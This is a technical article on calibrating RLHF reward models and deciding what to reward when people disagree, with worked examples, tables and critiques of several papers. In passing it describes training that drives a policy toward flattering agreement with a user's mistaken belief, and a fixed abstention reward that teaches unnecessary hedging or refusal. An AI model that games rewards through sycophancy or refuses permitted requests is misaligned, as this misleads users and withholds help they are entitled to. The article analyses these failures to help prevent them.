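Shrinking the corrections reduces overfitting when there are many slices. For example, if true gaps have a spread of 2 points and each estimate has a standard error of 3.3, the typical error is 2 points without correction. Correcting each slice by its full measured gap raises it to 3.3, while shrinking the corrections first lowers it to 1.7.

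In PEBS, Raj applies the same idea to individual raters. The method needs at least three past ratings from each rater, though the PRISM test required six. It fits a straight line that converts the reward model's scores into that person's ratings, then shrinks the line's slope and intercept towards the population's. The drop in error on PRISM described earlier was 8.58% (95% interval 7.59% to 9.42%) compared with using one line for everyone. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced error by 7.02%, so most of the gain came from fitting each person separately, though shrinkage improved predictions for 77% of raters.

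Much of the gain doesn't depend on the reward model. When Raj scrambled the rewards so that they contained no information, adjusting for each person's usual generosity still reduced the error.

The shrinkage correction reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms but by only 1.21% on a set of ratings grouped by who wrote the responses. In another test, it increased the error for two of three Llama-based reward models trained to predict coherence, but reduced the error when models built on the same base predicted verbosity. Developers should therefore check a shrinkage correction on held-out data, even when the formula is standard.

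Raj also reports that a policy's training collapsed with uncorrected rewards but did not collapse with PEBS. Rescaling rewards changes the effective KL penalty, so increasing β alone might also have prevented the collapse.

Shrinkage assumes that slices resemble one another, so it undercorrects a slice that is truly very different from the rest. The political slice in the worked audit had a gap of 25 points and a standard error of 4.1. If the spread across slices were 5 points, shrinkage would correct only 15 of those 25 points. For an important slice, collecting more votes is better than relying on information from the others.

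### One round of multicalibration

When a prompt belongs to two slices, their separate corrections can conflict. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. Fedorova and colleagues describe an algorithm that achieves this by repeatedly correcting the largest remaining error.

Suppose developers have one vote on each of 1,000 pairs, with the longer response first in every pair. They round the predictions so that many pairs share the same value, then list the errors for each group at each value:

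| Group | Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Share of data × squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response at least twice as long | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.0045 |
| Political prompts | 60 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.0038 |
| Code prompts | 100 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.0006 |

The last column shows how much the Brier score would improve if the algorithm replaced the prediction with the observed rate. The political gap is larger, but the length group contains more pairs, so the algorithm corrects it first. It completes the first round by changing those 200 predictions from 0.80 to 0.65.

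Suppose 40 of the political pairs are also in the length group, so their prediction is now 0.65, but people chose the longer response in only 20 of them. These 40 pairs now have the largest remaining error, so the second round lowers their predictions to 0.50. The other 160 pairs in the length group still have a prediction of 0.65, although people chose the longer response in 110 of them, or 69%. Because correcting one group can increase the error in another, the algorithm continues until every group's error is below a set tolerance.

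Each round works with smaller sets of pairs, so the corrections start to overfit. An agreement rate from 40 votes has a standard error of 8 points, so a correction of 15 points could be largely noise. Developers should stop when further rounds no longer improve predictions on held-out prompts.

The choice of groups also matters. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups whose calibration matters in itself, such as medical questions, from groups that are useful only because they reveal errors. They studied whether a language model's answers were correct, and their second kind of group included answers whose written reasoning expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Adding such groups to a topic-based correction reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15.0% on four question-answering benchmarks, while calibration by topic stayed about the same. Correcting only for the reasoning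 groups also improved calibration across topics, even though the algorithm had no topic labels.

Their predictors estimate correctness, not human preference, so these figures may not carry over to reward models. For preferences, differences in length or format might play the same role. Including bulleted answers as a group, for example, could expose errors that cancel out within a topic, even if an auditor has no interest in calibration on bulleted answers for its own sake.

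### What naming a group adds

Listing every group in advance is difficult, so *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* tests whether a program can find them. Its method, CaLLM, starts with a language model's stated confidence that people will prefer one response to another. It also uses the difference between the two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. A program called MCGrad then searches these features for groups where the confidence doesn't match human choices, and corrects the confidence.

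The tests used Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge and five datasets of human-labelled pairs. CaLLM reduced the largest calibration error by a median of 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for whether a response came from the judge's own model family. The best reductions from methods designed for particular biases were 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. CaLLM also raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average and reduced log loss by 24%.

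Some of those other methods use no human votes, so the comparison favours CaLLM. CaLLM also outperformed simpler calibration methods that did use votes, in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. However, it learns from thousands of votes and a representation of the text, which makes it partly a second preference model. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning what people like rather than from correcting the judge's biases.

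The researchers then told the program which position, length and family groups each pair belonged to. The table shows the largest error for the position groups:

| Dataset | Pairs | Groups not named | Groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4% | 12.5% |

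Naming the length groups reduced their error by a further 32% on average, while the gains for model family were small. The paper claims that naming groups always lowers the error, but with a second judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, the position error on MT-Bench rose slightly, from 11.8% to 12.0%. With only 709 pairs, naming a group can't make up for the lack of data.

The paper also proves when an unnamed group will benefit. The features must contain enough information about either the group or the judge's errors on it, but the program doesn't have to recognise the group's members. Suppose a tenth of the votes come from people whose support for the first response is 30 points higher than predicted, while everyone else's is 3.3 points lower, so the errors cancel overall. If the features describe only the two responses, and both groups judge similar responses, no correction based on those features can detect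 these errors.

Recording each voter's group would reveal uneven calibration across groups, but developers would also need to know each user's group to correct the predictions. According to the paper, its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and groups missing from the calibration data may get no protection.

CaLLM corrects judges that compare two responses. It outputs a probability for each pair, but reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each response, so using CaLLM with a reward model would require another step. The corrected probabilities can also favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no set of single scores can reproduce. Developers could use these probabilities to audit or relabel pairs, but the paper leaves correcting single-response scores to future work.

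### Replacing scores with ranks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense. A response's calibrated reward is the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that the reward model scores below it, with ties counting as half. If a response scores higher than 12 of 16 sampled responses and lower than the other four, its calibrated reward is 0.75, which doesn't mean that 75% of people would prefer it to some alternative.

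The method converts scores to these ranks, reshapes the ranks to suit how developers will use the policy, then trains on the result. With best-of-N sampling, for example, only the highest-scoring response reaches the user, so differences near the top matter most. On helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation data, the method improved win rates by 3–8% over other training methods when the evaluation used the same sampling procedure as the intended product. Without the reshaping step, it roughly matched leading methods on ordinary win rates.

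Ranks remove differences between prompts in the level and scale of scores. They also limit the influence of extreme scores, such as those given to flattering responses in the earlier example about a user's mistaken belief. Training at β = 0.1 on the raw scores raised agreement with the user from 20% to 99.6%, whereas training on ranks would raise it to 42%. Halving the raw scores so that they span 0 to 1 would give 65%, so part of the improvement comes from the narrower range of rewards.

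But ranks discard the size of the margins between scores, which calibration to human preferences depends on. Sixteen responses whose scores differ by hundredths of a point get the same ranks as sixteen whose scores differ by several points. On a contested prompt, this can turn a slight preference into a large reward difference, much as standardised advantages do. If a length bias puts the wrong response first, ranking also preserves that error.

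### When the policy changes

All these corrections depend on the responses that developers used to fit them, and training changes the policy's responses. A length curve fitted to answers of 500 to 2,000 characters is unreliable for an answer of 4,000. If 1% of the starting model's answers are flattering, they have little effect on a fitted temperature or the correction for a multicalibration group, but most answers may be flattering later in training. When the reward is a response's rank against sampled responses from the starting model, all of the policy's responses get a reward of 1 once they beat every sample, so training can no longer favor the better ones.

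Huang and colleagues avoided drift by scoring all the responses before training began. In reinforcement learning, developers can easily refit the length curve at each checkpoint because it needs no human votes. But if the policy has learned to write longer answers only where detail helps, correcting scores with the new curve will subtract that improvement as if it were bias. Developers can use new human votes to tell improvement from bias, and they also need new votes to update temperatures and multicalibration groups. If a slice needs a new correction at every checkpoint, adjusting its scores may no longer be less work than retraining the reward model.

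## Retraining the reward model and deciding what to reward where people disagree

If corrections to a reward model's scores can't keep up with changes in the policy, developers can retrain the reward model with richer labels or different loss functions, which can help it predict when people disagree. They still have to decide what the policy should say when the model correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer the other.

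### Training on vote shares

The simplest change is to use soft labels. If three of four annotators choose response A, the label is 0.75 and the training penalty is

penalty = −[0.75 × ln p + 0.25 × ln(1 − p)],

where p is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. The penalty is lowest at p = 0.75, a margin of 1.10. Training on every vote separately has the same effect, except that pairs with more votes count for more.

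Soft labels made predictions of real users' votes less overconfident in the experiment by Fang and colleagues described earlier. They also used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small policy, and scored the results with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. Soft and majority labels worked about equally well for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the scores, the policy soon got worse with majority labels, and the paper reports no such decline with soft labels. Because UltraRM gives each response a single score, the test can't show whether the responses still reflected minority preferences.

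Soft labels are noisy when each pair gets only a few votes. Four annotators will all agree 16% of the time on a pair that splits people 60/40, and with a unanimous label, as with a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the reward margin grows. Soft labels also don't stop the reward model from relying on shortcuts such as length.

### A margin term scaled by disagreement

Many datasets have only one vote per pair. Padmakumar and colleagues estimated the missing disagreement by having Llama-3 70B, a general-purpose language model, judge each training pair ten times. They turned the ten verdicts into a number between 0 and 1:

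m = |verdicts for A − 5| / 5.

Ten identical verdicts give an m of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. They then subtracted m from the margin between the chosen and rejected responses in the training penalty:

penalty = −ln sigmoid(margin − m).

At a margin of 1.4, the penalty is 0.22 when m is 0 and 0.51 when m is 1. The reward model therefore has to separate the scores further on unanimous pairs to get the same penalty.

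On 106 pairs of responses to prompts with several correct answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and the estimated share of people who preferred each response rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The average error fell from 26 to 23 percentage points. Results on prompts with one correct answer hardly changed. In the paper's example comparing "fall" and "summer" as the best season, the probability for the favoured response dropped from 0.85 to 0.62. The probability for Paris over London as the capital of France stayed at 0.99.

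The improvement is uncertain. With 106 pairs, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, and the correlation fell on two of the six datasets. The researchers also downloaded the baseline model, whereas they trained the new one themselves and chose the best of several learning rates. They didn't train a model with the same recipe but no margin term, so the recipe may account for some of the gain.

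The formula widens the margins on clear pairs but does little to shrink them on contested ones, because an m of 0 leaves the ordinary penalty unchanged. If 90% of recorded choices favour A and m is 0.8, the penalty is lowest when the model predicts about a 95% chance that A is preferred. If 60% favour A and m is 0.2, the best prediction is about 61%. Developers who use the method should therefore check calibration on clear pairs afterwards.

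The ten verdicts also come from one language model, so they measure how consistently that model judges a pair. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can stand in for varied human opinion, and they describe collecting several human votes per pair as better but more expensive.

### Predicting a spread as well as a score

A single score can't distinguish indifference among annotators from conflict between them. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response. They modeled an annotator's opinion of a response as a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the difference between the draws for two responses determines the annotator's verdict. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and a larger one is a significant preference.

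Suppose the difference between two responses averages zero. A Bradley–Terry model would give each a 0.50 chance whatever the spread, but the new model's predictions depend on it:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference for either | Significant preference for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79% | 21% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

Training adjusts the means and variances until these percentages match the annotators' labels. To find contested pairs, the researchers subtract a multiple of the two standard deviations from the difference between the two means. A low result suggests that annotators disagree about the pair.

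On MultiPref, this method detected strongly contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Both models had an accuracy of 66%. An older mean-and-variance method, which ignored ties and preference strength, had an AUROC of 0.55 and an accuracy of 53%. The labels for ties and preference strength therefore seem to matter, although the two methods also differ in how they treat similar responses. On HelpSteer2, the best detector was a model that predicted the distribution of annotators' 1–5 scores, with an AUROC of 0.65.

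An AUROC of 0.62 is still modest. If the detector's scores are roughly normally distributed, a threshold that flags a fifth of agreed pairs would catch about a third of the strongly contested ones. In a set of 900 agreed and 100 strongly contested pairs, it would flag about 213, of which only 33 would be strongly contested. The detector could help developers decide where to collect more votes, but it is too unreliable to use for automatically selecting prompts that need special treatment.

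### Fixing the scale with two anchor labels

Choices between two responses can't determine the scale of the variances by themselves. The fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 set that scale when annotators say how strongly they prefer a response, but many datasets record only which response was preferred.

Fang and colleagues solve this with two yes-or-no labels on individual responses, which they call anchors. One says whether a response clears a low bar for quality and the other whether it clears a high bar. Let the bars be τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the normal-distribution values that correspond to the shares of people who think the response clears each bar. The standard deviation s and mean r are then

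s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

For example, suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If 84% of people think a response clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, which means people disagree more.

The researchers trained reward models on vote shares and anchor labels together. All the models below started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the anchors came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model acting as a judge:

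| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE accuracy | PPE Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Mean, variance and anchors | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
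| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean, variance and anchors | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Anchors clearly helped on RewardBench, where one response is usually better. On PPE's votes from real users, anchors helped after training on HelpSteer3, but the plain Bradley–Terry model did slightly better after training on MultiPref. The RewardBench gain may come partly from what the smaller model learned from the judge's labels.

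The proof assumes that developers know what share of people would place a response above each bar. In the experiments on real data, a judge model scored each response and the researchers set the bars at fixed percentiles of those scores. The resulting labels contain no information about how people differ, so the predicted spread might reflect how hard it is to guess the judge's score. Anchors weakened the correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations, but the paper doesn't test whether the standard deviations match human disagreement. A small number of human anchor labels, with several people rating each response, would allow that test.

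Fang and colleagues also tried choosing responses by a low percentile of the predicted reward distribution, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. This improved the scores UltraRM gave in best-of-N sampling. Suppose response A has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, while response B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation gives −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is chosen. If the spread measures disagreement among people, this method favours answers that few people dislike over answers that more people love, so developers who adopt it to make training more stable are also deciding whose preferences to favour.

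### Lack of data and disagreement

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar examples or because people disagree. More votes reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. If people split 60/40 on a prompt, going from ten votes to 1,000 cuts the standard error of the estimated split from 15 percentage points to 1.5, but the split stays at 60/40.

Training several reward models and comparing their predictions can help to separate the two. In the hypothetical example below, five models judge two pairs. The total variance of a vote is 0.25 in both cases, and *RewardUQ* gives the standard formula for dividing it:

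| Five predictions | Average | Variance between the models' predictions | Average variance of votes within each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The models all predict that people will split evenly on the first pair. Their predictions for the second pair differ, so more votes on similar pairs should help. This interpretation is reliable only if the models don't share a bias, because five models that all rely on response length to predict preferences will make similar predictions and still be wrong.

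*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty from lack of data. One trains several small output layers, another trains several sets of lightweight adapters, a third randomly switches off parts of one model, and the fourth uses Bayesian statistics on the final layer. Each method gives a range for every score. If response A scores 2.4 and response B scores 1.0, each give or take 0.5, the margin could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.4, and the probability that a person prefers A anywhere from 0.60 to 0.92.

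The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but several output layers did better than it after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. Model size and the starting model mattered more than the method. For the two methods that left the underlying language model fixed, starting from an existing reward model worked much better than starting from a general-purpose model.

For the two model sizes examined in detail, the upper and lower bounds had calibration errors below 1%. Wide bounds make low errors easier to achieve, because a range of 0 to 1 is never wrong. In the comparison, methods therefore also score better for being confident when they are right. The comparison uses RewardBench, which has few contested pairs, and doesn't train a policy, so it can't show whether developers could use these estimates to identify where extra votes would be wasted.

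Developers who average several reward models should compare the models' margins rather than their raw scores, since a constant difference between two models' scores would look like uncertainty. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by penalizing scores far from zero.

### One prompt, several defensible policies

Suppose a user asks, "My friend's partner is cheating on her. Should I tell her?" Response A advises telling her, response B advises staying out of it, and response C sets out the case for each. In a large survey, 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. Each camp rates the responses out of ten:

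| Response | Larger camp (60%) | Smaller camp (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: tell her | 10 | 2 |
| B: stay out of it | 2 | 10 |
| C: the case for each | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A calibrated reward model gives A a 0.60 chance of being preferred to B. That prediction is compatible with all the following policies:

| What developers reward | What users see | Average rating, larger camp | Average rating, smaller camp |
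|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's preference | A | 10 | 2 |
| The worst-served group's satisfaction | C | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Each user's own preference | A or B, to match the user | 10 | 10 |
| Several reward functions, sampled by weight | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| A written rule to present both views | C | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Personalisation looks best here because the table measures only how much people like the answer. It leaves out whether the advice is good for the friend, whether users should hear the other side, and what developers need to know about those users.

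### Following the average

A single Bradley–Terry reward model would rank A first, since 60% of people also prefer it to C. This approach requires no information about users and gives most people the answer they like best. It is also a sensible default when the minority vote comes mainly from mistakes. Its main drawback is that training at a typical KL penalty can make the policy give A nearly every time, even though only 60% of people prefer it.

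The "average" preference can also mean either the response with the highest average rating or the one most people prefer. Here A has the highest average rating, 6.8, against 6.5 for C. If both camps rated C at 7, C would have the highest average rating, but 60% of people would still prefer A. Votes alone don't measure how much each camp would lose from a compromise.

### Protecting the worst-served group

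MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a reward model for each group and then looks for the policy that is best for whichever group does worst:

maximise, over policies, the smallest group's value of (average reward − β × KL),

where "smallest" refers to the value and not to the number of people. With these ratings it chooses C. If C weren't available, it would alternate equally between A and B, for an average rating of 6 in each camp.

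The method is attractive when one group would otherwise lose out on many prompts. But it can give a small group with unusual preferences a lot of influence, even when the change harms everyone else more than it helps that group.

MaxMin also compares scores between groups, which ordinary preference data can't support. Adding ten points to all the smaller camp's ratings wouldn't change any of its choices, but it would make the larger camp the worse-off group under every policy, so MaxMin would always choose A. Each group's reward model has an arbitrary zero point, so developers need a way to put the groups' scores on a common scale. Anchor labels from members of each group, such as whether a response is acceptable, could provide that scale if the groups mean the same thing by "acceptable".

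A separate reward model learns only from its own group's votes, so a small group's model has little to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses this by learning common features from everyone's votes and weighting them separately for each group. In the example, both camps might value kindness and clarity but weigh honesty and privacy differently. The larger camp's votes would then help the model learn what a kind answer looks like for the smaller one.

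They tested the method on film reviews and school mathematics, with simulated groups. The table shows how well the policy served the smaller group, on a scale where a policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics:

| Smaller group's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
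| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep helped most when the group was tiny. On mathematics, separate reward models did better when the group supplied at least 15% of the data. The researchers also gave the two groups a common preference, for concise reviews or correct answers, which favours a method designed to find shared features. Real groups may have less in common on the prompts they disagree about.

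Both methods need annotators sorted into groups. If developers sort them by characteristics such as age or nationality, they may have to collect sensitive information, and someone has to choose the categories. The two camps in the example might not divide by age, religion or nationality, in which case protecting the worst-served nationality wouldn't protect the people who prefer B.

Developers can instead infer the groups from the votes, and Mukherjee and colleagues point to a clustering algorithm by Chakraborty and colleagues that does this. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) sorted 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses, into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters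 fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

This is weak evidence about real users. The study used only 20 prompts and simple logistic regression, and the pooled model was less accurate than guessing. The clusters matched the true groups only partly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. After the change, the cluster the paper calls the majority became the worst served, at 63.5% compared with 68.8% and 73.1% for the other two. The researchers didn't train a policy, and a deployed system would need to work out which cluster a new user belonged to.

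### Fitting each user

Personalisation avoids fixed groups by learning each user's preferences. Gârbacea describes systems that put a user's past interactions in the prompt, learn a small set of parameters for that user, or split the reward into a shared part and a part that varies by user. The prompt-based method needs no retraining but can only use as much history as fits in the prompt. Learned parameters can change behaviour more deeply, but they have to be stored and updated.

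The case for personalisation is strongest for matters of taste, such as length, formality and technical detail. Gârbacea argues that people with unusual preferences gain from it while others lose nothing, and cites improvements of 15–30% over non-personalised models on the LaMP benchmark. Those gains are on tasks where the aim is to match the user.

Advice is harder because a personalised system may repeat a user's own inclination back to them, perhaps when another view would be most useful. If it has learned that a user avoids conflict, it would recommend staying out of it, and if it has learned the opposite, it would recommend telling the friend. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can create filter bubbles, fix people's values in place and make manipulation easier, but argues that shared safety limits can keep these risks manageable. Such limits can rule out dangerous answers, but both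 answers here are acceptable, so the limits wouldn't stop the system from telling each user what they already think.

Personalisation also needs a default for new users, who have no history. Until the system has enough data about them, it has to follow the average or use one of the other approaches.

### Keeping several reward functions

Halpern and colleagues preserve the disagreement among annotators without identifying anyone. They train a small collection of reward functions, each with a weight, and call the collection pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favour a response matches the share of annotators who favour it. In the example, functions that favour A would have a total weight of 0.6 and those that favour B a total weight of 0.4. Developers then train a separate policy on each function.

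The researchers build the collection one function at a time. They train the first on vote shares. If it favours A, the collection's prediction for this pair is 100%, which is 40 points too high, so training pushes the next function towards B. After adding each function, they recalculate all the weights to reduce the remaining error.

In tests on four datasets, two to four functions predicted vote shares better than any single function could, and the gains levelled off at around six. This comparison counts a single function as predicting 100% of the vote for one response, so its squared error on a pair where the vote splits 60/40 is at least 0.16. A Bradley–Terry model that predicts 0.60 would have no error on that pair. The result therefore shows that a few fixed functions can reproduce divided votes, but not that they predict the divisions better than an ordinary reward model trained on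 soft labels.

The benefit comes from having several policies. Developers can show users a range of answers, combine them into one, let each user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Random selection means users continue to see both answers, which is useful for stories and brainstorming. For advice, however, if users divide like the annotators, random selection would give 48% of them the answer they like less, compared with 40% if everyone got A. Someone who asked twice might also get opposite recommendations.

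The collection may not represent real points of view either. Suppose a second prompt also splits people 60/40. Developers can't tell from the vote shares whether the same people are in the minority both times, so a function could combine two opinions even if nobody holds both. In the MultiPref experiment, the second function's rankings were negatively correlated with those of six of the other seven. That function might represent a neglected minority, or it might mainly cancel the other functions' errors. Developers should read what each policy writes before offering it to users as a perspective.

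Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme functions without losing much calibration, but their definition of "extreme" is too loose to help when people are very divided. On MultiPref, even the best function would disagree with about 37% of votes. With a squared calibration error of 0.01, the strictest version of the definition would count a function as extreme only if it disagreed with at least 104% of votes, which is impossible.

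They also say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive subjects. Matching the population's opinions isn't always the right aim, even when it is possible.

### Applying a written rule

Developers can instead write down what the policy should do and reward it for complying. The right rule depends on why people disagree. If a prompt is ambiguous, asking what the user meant can resolve the disagreement. In the example of the friend's affair, asking how certain the user is would help, but people would still disagree after hearing the answer. Presenting both views suits that kind of disagreement better. Abstaining suits requests where either answer could do serious harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of refusing whenever anyone considers a request unsafe.

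Suppose developers reward a direct answer according to the predicted share of people who prefer it to the opposing answer, and give a balanced answer or an abstention a fixed reward of 0.70. A direct answer then earns more only when its predicted support exceeds 70%. On the 60/40 prompt, a calibrated model gives A a reward of 0.60, so training favours C. If an overconfident model predicted 0.80, training would favour A. The rule therefore depends on the model being calibrated on the prompts where reward models tend to be overconfident.

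The fixed reward also affects clear prompts for which the reward model has too little data. If the model predicts 0.65 for an answer that nearly everyone would prefer, the policy will learn to hedge or refuse unnecessarily. Developers should collect more votes on such prompts instead of assuming that people disagree whenever a prediction is near 0.50. They also need an evaluation that does not penalise the behaviour they are training, since the judges described earlier marked down clarifying questions.

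A written rule has two advantages over a reward learned only from votes. Outsiders can read and criticise it, and developers can apply it consistently when a majority's preference would vary from prompt to prompt. But it moves the judgement from annotators to the people who write the rule, who may be fewer and less representative. Halpern and colleagues point out that even an apparently neutral answer can contain a hidden bias in its framing. In the example, C could describe one choice as "being honest" and the other as "avoiding the problem".

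Someone also has to decide which disagreements deserve a balanced answer. If 40% of people prefer a response that repeats a factual error, a rule based only on vote shares would reward answers that present the error as one of two reasonable views. An exception for settled facts avoids this, but whoever writes the rule then has to say which facts are settled.
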